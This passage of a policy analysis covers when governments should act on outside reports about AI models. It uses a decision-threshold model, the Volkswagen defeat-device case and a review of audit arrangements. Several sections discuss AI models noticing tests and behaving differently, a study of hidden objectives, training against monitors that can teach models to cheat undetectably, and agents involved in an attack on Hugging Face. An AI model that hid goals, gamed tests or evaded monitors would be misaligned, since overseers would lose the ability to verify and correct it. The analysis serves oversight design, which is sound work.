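which means that d must be below 78.25/108, or about 72%. The government should test first unless nearly three quarters of the harm would happen before the result came in.

The example supports testing first much more strongly than suspending on the report alone. If 4% of models were flawed instead of 5%, a model with a report against it would have exactly a 25% chance of being flawed, and suspending it would be no better than doing nothing. The same would be true if reports appeared for 12.6% of sound models instead of 10%. Nobody knows these rates to within a few percentage points, so the example supports immediate suspension only weakly.

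Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds, one for starting to test and another for acting without a test. With the accuracy and costs assumed above, they depend on how much harm falls during the test:

| Share of harm that falls during the test | Test if p is above | Suspend without testing if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 76% |
| 25% | 2.4% | 49% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 37% |
| 75% | 6.9% | 29% |

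The table also supports routine testing before release. An unreleased model does no harm to the public while testers examine it, so the first row applies, and the assumed 5% share of flawed models is already above the 1.8% threshold. This conclusion assumes that the test is free and causes no delay, but a real test costs money and may delay the launch.

### How delay, open weights and the reporter change the answer

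A slow test matters most when the harm comes early. Suppose criminals have learned of a jailbreak and half of the remaining harm occurs every ten days. The harm would then reach the 72% limit after about 19 days, so a 30-day test would be worse than suspending at once. If the harm were spread evenly over six months, only about a sixth of it would occur during a 30-day test, and testing first would be much better than suspending at once.

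A government can also suspend the model during the test and restore it if it passes. Leaving all 135 reported models in use during the test loses 120C multiplied by the share of the harm that falls in that period. Suspending them loses 95C multiplied by the share of the suspension's cost that falls in it. If the two shares are equal, suspending them loses less. But the first days of a suspension often account for a disproportionate share of its cost, because customers whose work has stopped may start moving to a competitor on the first day. If the test period contained 10% of the harm and 20% of the cost, leaving the models in use would lose 12C and suspending them would lose 19C.

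The calculation changes when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, so if publication happens during the test, d is close to 100%. The loss from testing first would then be 124.75C, more than from doing nothing. The sensible response is to delay publication while the test runs, if the government has the power to do so. If the loss from the delay were a tenth of the loss from a needless suspension, the total loss would be only about 26C. Once the weights are public, a suspension prevents little. If it could prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold for acting would rise from 25% to 77%.

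A reporter's interests affect how often they report sound models. If a competitor complained about 30% of sound models, there would be 285 false alarms for every 40 real flaws, and p would fall to about 12%. The government should then test the model but not suspend it. An employee who risked her career by speaking up might report only 2% of sound models. If she still reported 80% of flawed ones, p would be about 68%, and testing first would be worthwhile only if less than about 6% of the harm fell during the test.

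Two independent reports are much stronger evidence than one. With the original reporting rates, a second report would raise p from 30% to 77%. The other companies' calls to US officials about Fable 5 would have had this effect only if those companies had tested the model themselves.

In the example, even an instant government test is worse than suspending every reported model if the test catches fewer than about a quarter of the flaws. That could happen if the models behaved differently during testing, as some of Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

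### The Volkswagen case

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, had learned that some European diesel cars passed their official tests but polluted much more on the road, and it wanted to see whether European diesels sold in the United States did the same. The first contact between the ICCT and a team at West Virginia University was on 15 November 2012, according to the team's slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to team member Thiruvengadam (2019).

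The researchers fitted a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable instruments and drove them over five set routes. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The instruments measured nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

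Both Volkswagens had nonetheless passed the standard laboratory test at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator. If CARB had responded to the study by repeating that test, it would have cleared them.

The university published its findings in May 2014, and CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking questions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December it started a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars to update their software. CARB let the recall go ahead but warned that it would check the results.

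CARB began those checks on 6 May 2015. On the road, the updated software reduced emissions somewhat but left them far higher than expected. CARB's engineers then designed a laboratory test that repeatedly ran one part of the official cycle, and emissions kept rising as the car ran. They showed Volkswagen the results on 8 July. The two regulators also made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation.

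On 3 September Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", software that detected official tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software switched the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them afterwards.

The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, about 16 months after the university published its study. The notice covered roughly 482,000 cars with emissions up to 40 times the limit, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The regulators publicly credited the outside researchers with drawing attention to the problem.

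CARB then told manufacturers that it would use enhanced tests on modern diesel cars, and the EPA announced extra testing too. CARB (2015) used a new screening test on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger engines. On 2 November the EPA issued a second notice covering cars with those engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a partial settlement of $14.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

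The outside study was a strong reason to investigate but a weaker basis for punishment, because it covered only three cars and did not establish why two of them polluted so much. CARB's tests ruled out Volkswagen's explanations and made it hard for the company to offer new ones.

The delay was also tolerable by the standard of the worked example. If a car stays on the road for 15 years, 16 months is about 9% of its life, so most of the pollution was still to come when the EPA acted. Even then, the regulators limited their response to blocking sales of the new 2016 diesels, and owners could still drive and resell the cars they had.

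The EPA had good reason to test cars outside the standard cycle before a university did it for about $69,000. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency had repeatedly caught manufacturers using defeat devices since the 1970s, and Volkswagen itself had paid a $120,000 penalty in 1974. Yet the EPA was testing only a few dozen cars a year. The case therefore does not show that regulators can leave discovery to outsiders.

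### Where the comparison with AI fails

The closest similarity is that both systems may detect when they are being tested. Language models may also behave differently during tests, even if their developers didn't intend it. In both cases, a government should repeat what the reporter did before following its usual procedure.

But the regulators had a legal limit on nitrogen oxides and instruments that could measure them. A car that emitted 20 times the limit on the road was not performing as its maker had claimed, regardless of who tested it. No comparable limit exists for how much a model may help with hacking, and test results depend on how testers elicit the model's capabilities, so two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model.

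The researchers could also borrow or buy a car, and the manufacturer could not alter it overnight. An AI developer can change a model on its servers before anyone has replicated a finding, or close the researcher's account. Outside reports about AI can therefore become hard to verify more quickly, which is a reason to preserve the evidence on the day a report arrives.

Unlike the road measurements, which did not help anyone pollute, a published jailbreak can help an attacker, so the report itself may increase the harm done while a government tests. AI harm may also arrive suddenly, in a single attack, whereas the cars polluted a little every day. Sixteen months would be far too long for a government to investigate a model that was helping someone make a weapon.

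The EPA and CARB had leverage over Volkswagen that US officials lack over AI developers. No manufacturer may sell a new car in the United States without an EPA certificate, so the regulators could withhold approval of the next year's cars until Volkswagen explained itself. American law requires no such certificate for an AI model. US officials who want an explanation from a reluctant developer have to rely on goodwill or use a much blunter measure, as they did in June.

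### Arguments for relying on outside reports

The usual argument for acting on outside reports is speed. The reporter has already found the problem, while a government starting its own search may take weeks to find it or may miss it. But a good report can take a long time to produce. The diesel researchers needed about 18 months from first contact to publication. Once a report arrives, the government can use some of the search time it saved to check the findings. A competent tester who has the prompts can often repeat a jailbreak in an afternoon.

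Outsiders also have a wider range of expertise than any public body could employ. A hospital's engineers may notice a fault in medical software that a team of hackers would overlook, and a company under attack has records that no tester could create. But someone who can find a problem may be poor at judging how much it matters. A security researcher can show that a model writes an exploit but may not know whether criminals already have a better one.

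Thousands of people will find flaws that a small office misses, but they will also raise more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people independently examine each model, each with a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw if one exists and a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm if none does. About 99% of flawed models will get at least one report, but so will 63% of sound ones. If 5% of models are flawed, a model with at least one report against it has only about an 8% chance of being flawed. With this many people reporting, a government has good reason to have a testing office that can sort through the reports, but little reason to suspend a model after any single one.

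If a government acted on reports alone, companies would also have more reason to complain about competitors' sound models, because one complaint could take a product off the market. In the worked example, a rise of less than three percentage points in the false-alarm rate was enough to make suspending a model on a report alone worse than doing nothing.

### Arguments for requiring a government test

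Government testers have no competing product to sell and don't depend on the developer for their next contract, so they should be more neutral than most outsiders who report risks. But they still work for people with interests of their own. For example, the National Security Agency, which reviewed Amazon's finding, had reportedly already been pressing for controls on Anthropic.

Fairness to the developer is a better argument. A company should know the accusation against it, see the evidence and have a chance to answer before it loses its product. In September 2015 CARB listed Volkswagen's violations in a letter and gave the company 45 business days to respond, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. Anthropic had 90 minutes and no earlier notice of a national security threat, according to a source familiar with the company, cited in IBTimes UK's *Why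 Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The administration says it first asked for a fix or a withdrawal.

A test does not guarantee a fair hearing, though. If the government keeps the results secret, the developer cannot respond to them. A company can also abuse a long hearing, as Volkswagen did when it spent more than a year offering other explanations for its cars' excess emissions while knowing the real cause. In an emergency, a government can act first and hear the company within days, provided the measure ends automatically if officials do not confirm their suspicion.

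Governments also hold secret intelligence, which can change both p and H. For example, if US officials were right to suspect that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, waiting for a test in June would have been much more dangerous than it looked to outsiders. But officials can cite secret evidence to defend a bad decision as easily as a good one. An inspector general or a judge with a security clearance could check the evidence without publishing it.

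The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill in Congress cited by the Congressional Research Service, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. That requirement differs from a rule that bars a government from restricting a released model until the government has tested it. Under such a rule, a developer could keep a dangerous model on sale by delaying testers' access, so the rule would need an exception for developers that obstruct the test.

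Neither side's arguments support relying on outside reports alone or government tests alone. Outside reports are better at showing a government where to look, while its own tests are better at establishing whether a finding justifies taking an AI system away from its owner and users.

### A graded response

Governments can avoid much of the dilemma by matching the cost of each step to the strength of the evidence. If a measure costs a fraction a of a full suspension and prevents a fraction b of the harm, the threshold becomes

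aC/(aC + bH)

Suppose that blocking one technique costs a fifth as much as suspending the whole model and prevents 60% of the harm. With H = 3C, the threshold falls from 25% to 0.2/(0.2 + 1.8), or 10%. The single report in the worked example, with its 30% probability, is well above this threshold and would justify the block while testers investigated. A complaint from the competitor who often accused sound models, with its 12% probability, would barely justify it.

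There are four steps, and each requires more than the one before:

| Step | What the report should contain | What the government should add |
|---|---|---|
| Request the evidence | The model and version, the date, what the reporter did or saw, the harm feared, any interest in the outcome, and a way to reply | An order or request to the developer to preserve its logs and the exact version |
| Replicate | The exact prompts, settings and tools; the number of attempts, including failures; whether the safeguards were on; full transcripts | A test that copies the reporter's conditions, followed by variations |
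| Impose a narrow interim measure | How easily others could find or use the technique, whether anyone is already doing so, and what might block it | A successful replication, or a written reason for not waiting; an end date |
| Restrict the model | Results on hard, unpublished tasks, with the same tasks tried on rival models | Its own comparison, the developer's answer, and reasons why a narrower measure would not be enough |

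The first step, asking the developer for its records, should be easy to trigger because it takes little effort. A short anonymous message is enough if it identifies the model and describes something specific. Requiring a finished technical study at this stage would exclude victims and many employees. The government should also ask the developer whether it already knew of the problem.

Replication needs much more detail, including any failed attempts, because testers cannot tell from successes alone whether a technique works nine times in ten or once in a thousand. Testers should first reproduce the reported result, then change the wording and the targets to see whether the technique is narrow or universal. For an incident, investigators need the victim's server logs instead of prompts, and should compare them with the developer's logs. For alleged misconduct, the report should identify the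 broken promise and the documents or people that could prove the breach.

The interim measure should cover as little as possible. It might block one technique, require identity checks for certain kinds of work, limit the number of requests, or delay the release of model weights. A developer could often apply it within hours and remove it as quickly. It should expire after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the government has replicated the finding by then. If the developer has refused access to its model, the government should extend the period until the developer cooperates.

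A full restriction requires evidence about consequences, including a comparison with rival models. By this standard, Amazon's report on Fable 5, as outsiders have described it, justified an immediate replication and perhaps a narrow interim measure, but not a full restriction without a test on harder targets. A severity scale like the one Anthropic has proposed could help officials choose among these steps.

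A government would have good reason to impose a restriction before testing if an attack was already under way and no narrower measure would stop it, since most of the harm could occur before any test was finished. In that case, the report should contain direct evidence of the attack, such as server logs, and preferably be confirmed by a second, independent source. Testing should start the same day. If the testers have not confirmed the danger by a date set in the order, the restriction should end automatically.

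## What makes an outside audit trustworthy?

Most of the American laws and proposals of 2026 rely on private auditors, not government staff, to check frontier developers' claims and practices. Governments have to decide how far to trust these audits, as with any other outside report. With audits, officials are more likely to trust a reassuring report too much than to take an alarming one too seriously, which was the danger in June.

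### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers generally choose their own auditors. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat a mistake from the bond market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop among rating agencies for the rating they wanted.

A company can improve its chances of getting a flawed model passed by shopping for an auditor, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of passing a model with a serious flaw. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, a company that quietly hires three and publishes only the best report has about a 49% chance of getting at least one pass.

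A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can happen when auditors depend on the companies they audit. Plants there that were likely to pollute heavily had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest in the old one.

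In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements, so auditors knew that somebody might check any of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average across pollutants. This reduction is modest compared with the normal variation between plants, but most of it came from the dirtiest ones.

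Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together.

The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI, but the remedy would be harder to apply. Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same measurements. Few groups can examine a frontier model, and they have different specialities, so random assignment might send a cybersecurity team to assess biological risks. Repeat checks would also be less conclusive, because two teams can miss the same dangerous ability.

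Even with central payment, AI auditors would depend on the companies they audit more than the pollution auditors did. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, takes no payment for its evaluations, but it needs developers to give it models and records. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Changing who pays METR would not remove that pressure, and taking away developers' power to decide which auditors return would reduce it more.

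### A clearinghouse for audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which Siegel Singh wrote with Nicholas Garcia, proposes a system similar to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay for the audits, but an auditor would not lose future work by displeasing a client.

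Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer a clearinghouse that assigns auditors over direct testing by a federal agency, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made such agencies easier for politicians to influence. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse too. An administration could pressure it to assign a hostile auditor to a developer the administration was in a dispute with, or a friendly one to a company it liked. Random assignment among qualified auditors would make that harder, and publishing the list of candidates for each audit would let outsiders check the selection.

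A bigger weakness is that the fees are voluntary. The developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join, and a member that received a harsh report could leave and stop paying. Congress could require membership for developers that sell to the federal government, or for the largest developers. CNBC reports that Anthropic has said money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

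### What different kinds of access can prove

An auditor with no financial ties to the developer can still reach the wrong conclusion if it has too little access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access provides all of them. The fourth kind is access to information from outside the model, such as how the company trained and tested it.

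| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | This jailbreak works on this product | The model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Grey-box | Also see, for example, the probabilities the model gave to other words, or its chain of thought | In some runs, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested | In the other runs, the model did not know |
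| White-box | Inspect and change the weights, and train the model further | The model failed these tasks even after the auditor had trained away its refusals | The developer follows its own safety policy |
| Records and staff | Read logs, test results and minutes, and question employees | The developer ran the tests it had promised before release | Those tests were good enough to find the danger |

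Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the value of deeper access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, none of which knew the goal, to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. A single failure could reflect the team's skill as well as its access, but the result is what one would expect from the table, since a hidden goal may not appear in any of the answers an auditor prompts.

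Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that studies deception by AI models, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but its warning is plausible because models can notice when they are being tested. An auditor who sees only good behaviour therefore needs another way to tell whether the model behaved well because it was being tested.

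Even with white-box access, auditors can't read a model's abilities directly from its weights, so they still have to run tests and work hard to elicit those abilities. They also need to review documents and talk to people, because the weights don't show how many copies of the model a company runs internally or whether managers ignored a warning.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* calls for this kind of evidence from developers, covering their internal incidents and whether training may have hidden signs of worse misbehaviour. If a developer punishes a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat less, or to cheat in ways the monitor does not detect. These two outcomes could look the same to someone testing the finished model, so an auditor would need the training history to have much chance of telling them apart.

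Developers have good reasons to limit access, since a leak of the weights or of unreleased methods could be dangerous and expensive. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This second method needs care because AI can miss things. When METR used an OpenAI model to analyse the Hugging Face records, one copy of the model overlooked a large amount of data. An auditor who receives only a summary cannot notice such an omission unless someone the auditor trusts can compare a sample of the summaries with the originals.

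### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an auditor had to assume.

An audit at AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, relies heavily on information from the company and mostly covers a particular system. A reader must trust that the company supplied the right version of the model, described its tests honestly and left out nothing important. The reader must also assume that the system has not changed much since the audit and that the main risks do not lie elsewhere in the company.

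At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. If a company claims that its staff investigate every serious alert, for example, auditors might check that claim against the alerts themselves. Readers of the audit no longer have to take the claim on trust, but they must still assume that the company's records are genuine and reasonably complete.

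AAL-3 removes more of these assumptions, but only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception serious enough to change the audit's conclusions. A reader of an AAL-3 audit must therefore still assume that the company has not organised a careful fraud, such as keeping a second set of logs or training a model on computers the auditors do not know about.

Even at AAL-4, a reader must trust that the auditors were competent and honest and applied a sensible standard. An honest company can also be wrong about its model. If nobody knows how to elicit a dangerous ability, proving that the company hid nothing will not reveal it.

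The Hugging Face attack shows the practical difference between the first two levels. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public products in early July could have been accurate and still missed the danger, because an internal research model ran most of the agents involved. An AAL-2 auditor reading recent security alerts might have found the 27 June alert, after which OpenAI's staff let the agents keep running. This assumes OpenAI would have shared the alert and the auditor would have understood its importance better than the staff on call did.

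Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet. Some co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, that would gain business if governments adopted the scheme. The levels are still useful to a sceptic because they make it harder to present a brief examination of one model as a judgement on a whole company.

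The levels would also need to expire. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, and they want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. If audits were only annual, a government could be relying on a report about a model the company had already replaced.

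### Who controls publication

In February and March 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' chains of thought. It also reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

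A company that can withhold information can obscure how serious an auditor's findings are, even without editing the auditor's conclusions. If METR found that a monitor had missed 40 of 50 planted attacks and the company withheld both numbers, METR could write only that the monitor had weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses this by stating that, except where it says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is a good practice, but it works only for readers who already trust METR.

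A regulator does not have to rely on such a statement if the auditor sends it the full report. California's expert group recommended in November that auditors give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu Agency. The public could then read a version without trade secrets or attack details, and officials could check that the developer had not removed embarrassing findings on the pretext of protecting that information.

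Developers should have some input before an audit is published, because auditors make mistakes. METR misunderstood an important name in OpenAI's records until its third visit. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. If the auditor published the company's comments along with its own response, readers could see whether the company was correcting a fact or objecting to an opinion it disliked.

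### What standard the auditor applies

An auditor who checks whether a developer has followed its own policy can give a perfect score to a company that carefully follows a weak one. The developer may even have a reason to promise less, since vague promises are hard to break. A government that set the standard would avoid this problem, but it might write a detailed rule that was out of date by the time auditors used it.

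The FRONTIER Act, the bill that has come closest to a national audit requirement in the United States, is meant to avoid both problems with one broad standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Licensed auditors would compete to develop methods for judging whether developers meet it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that helped draft the bill, argues that this would let testing keep up with the technology. But "adequate" leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement, and if developers can choose among licensed auditors, they will have reason to prefer the most lenient one.

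New York City's law on hiring software shows how a standard can fail because of what it leaves out. Since 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to publish a bias audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the law applies only where the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether it does.

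A law on frontier models could fail in the same way if it let developers decide which models or uses were risky enough to audit. An auditor might then examine a public chatbot thoroughly and never see the developer's internal agents.

### Who checks the auditor

Licensing auditors helps only if somebody examines their work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

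The Gujarat trial suggests that such a body should repeat some of the work itself. Suppose an auditor expects to earn G in future business from a false clean report. An inspector repeats a share q of all audits, a repeat exposes a false report with probability s, and exposure costs the auditor L. Lying then loses money on average if

qsL > G

If an auditor gains $200,000 from a false report and the inspector repeats one audit in five, the penalty has to exceed $1 million to deter false reports, even if repeats expose all of them. If repeats expose only a quarter of false reports, the penalty has to exceed $4 million, which may be more than a small auditor can pay. The share exposed could easily be that low in AI, because failed tests are hard to check.

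An inspector could raise s by testing auditors on problems with known answers. As in the hidden-goal experiment, the inspector could plant a fault in a model and see whether the auditor found it. This would catch incompetent auditors as well as dishonest ones. But an auditor could pass the test and still go easy on a real client, so the inspector would also need to repeat some real audits.

### The arrangements on offer

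Illinois has gone further than any other US state in requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires annual audits, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to commission an independent audit of their compliance and publish a summary, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

California has instead begun by regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with state AI laws to register from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not take jobs where an interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company within the previous 12 months. Mondaq's *California Establishes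 First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out these rules.

To register, an auditor must list its certifications and describe its services and procedures. Registration identifies the auditor to the public but does not show that it can test a frontier model. SB 813 adds a voluntary second tier of "independent verification organisations" with credentials from the state. Under an executive order, the state must publish the criteria for these organisations by 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Neither law requires a developer to be audited.

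The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators examine their models, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. While so few evaluators exist, a company could exploit the second exception by setting demanding qualifications and then reporting that nobody met them.

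The White House accord of 29 September encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies signed it before anyone had settled how to pay evaluators, what they should see or to whom they should report, and their later promise to hire an auditor leaves these questions open. A company could apparently keep that promise by hiring an accounting firm to review a few written procedures.

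Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic pays Faculty directly and has acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic was also discussing a trial with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money.

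OpenAI's November agreements bring in four groups with different assignments, so the groups will not necessarily check each other's work. The full contracts do not appear to be public. If they contain limits on publication like those METR accepted in the summer, outsiders will have to rely on the evaluators to disclose them.

| Arrangement | Must a developer have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Main weakness |
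|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if its revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer | A yearly check of systems that change every few weeks |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | The developer | Registration does not test an auditor's skill |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it has signed, with exceptions | The developer | It can argue that no qualified evaluator was available |
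| White House accord | No | The developer | No settled rules on access or reporting |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | No | Anthropic | Anthropic also pays Faculty |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | No | OpenAI | OpenAI restricts contact with its staff |

In all six arrangements, the developer chooses its own auditor, which is the feature of the old Gujarat system that the researchers most wanted to remove. An evaluator such as METR may be more principled than the average pollution auditor, and it has a public reputation to protect. But if governments make audits compulsory, many new firms will enter the business, and some will have less of a reputation to lose.

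### California's November recommendations

Newsom's September executive order also asked state agencies and four outside experts to recommend stronger rules. Their 16 November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An auditor working during training could raise a problem before a company had spent heavily on a launch, when it would cost less to fix.

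The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the group also suggested California consider having officials assign auditors. If legislators adopted both ideas, California would have most of the Gujarat system, but it would still need repeat checks and a way to pay auditors that did not depend on whether the developer was satisfied.

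One of the financial proposals could work against the others. The group proposes a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors, to help fund a public computing service called CalCompute. If developers can choose how much auditing to buy, the surcharge gives them a reason to buy less. A charge based on revenue or on the computing power used in training would avoid this.

According to UA.News, the group also recommended letting the state immediately shut down a model if strong evidence showed that it was about to cause a catastrophe or that people were in serious danger of losing control of it. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but it would have to be the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and end once the danger had passed. An auditor already working inside the company could be the first outsider to see such evidence, but might hesitate to report it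 knowing that the state could shut down the company's model within hours.

None of these recommendations is binding. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

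### Federal bills on auditing

Congress could override some of this work. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and would require them to undergo review by independent verification organisations that the government licenses. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about audits, risk transparency and incident reporting.

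Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that it would also expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. When the bill came out, Fathom had asked for powers of this kind that the government could use earlier, because it thought the government should not have to wait until a catastrophe was imminent. An audit that finds a gap is much more useful when the government can respond with measures short of a shutdown.

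By the end of November Trahan had not released the bill's full text. It was assigned to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress and may want stricter rules than Obernolte accepted in July, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

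Other Democrats have their own plans. Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Pramila Jayapal has proposed renewable federal charters for AI companies and testing high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release. Her plan would rely much less on private auditors, but the government would need far more testers than it has.

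### Could an audit protect the company instead?

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This might happen under one of California's new laws, which, according to Mondaq, allows an audit to help reduce a company's legal liability for harm caused by AI.

Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the hospital sues. In court, the developer presents a report from a state-credentialed auditor who found no problems. If the auditor examined only the public chatbot, the report is irrelevant to the break-in, but a judge or jury may still take it as a sign that the developer was careful. The hospital would then be worse off than if nobody had audited the developer.

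Supporters can reply that companies need some reason to buy an audit when no law requires one, and that lower liability is a strong one. The exchange is fair if the audit reduces the risk. To make that more likely, a law could limit the protection to the systems and dangers the auditor examined, and withdraw it if the company misled the auditor or has since changed the system substantially. A developer that wanted protection for its internal agents would then have to let the auditor examine them.

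Legislators could also make auditors partly liable for careless reports. Auditors who might have to pay damages would have a reason to ask questions their clients would rather avoid. But a large claim could bankrupt a small non-profit, and cautious groups might leave the work to large firms with good insurance but less expertise in AI.

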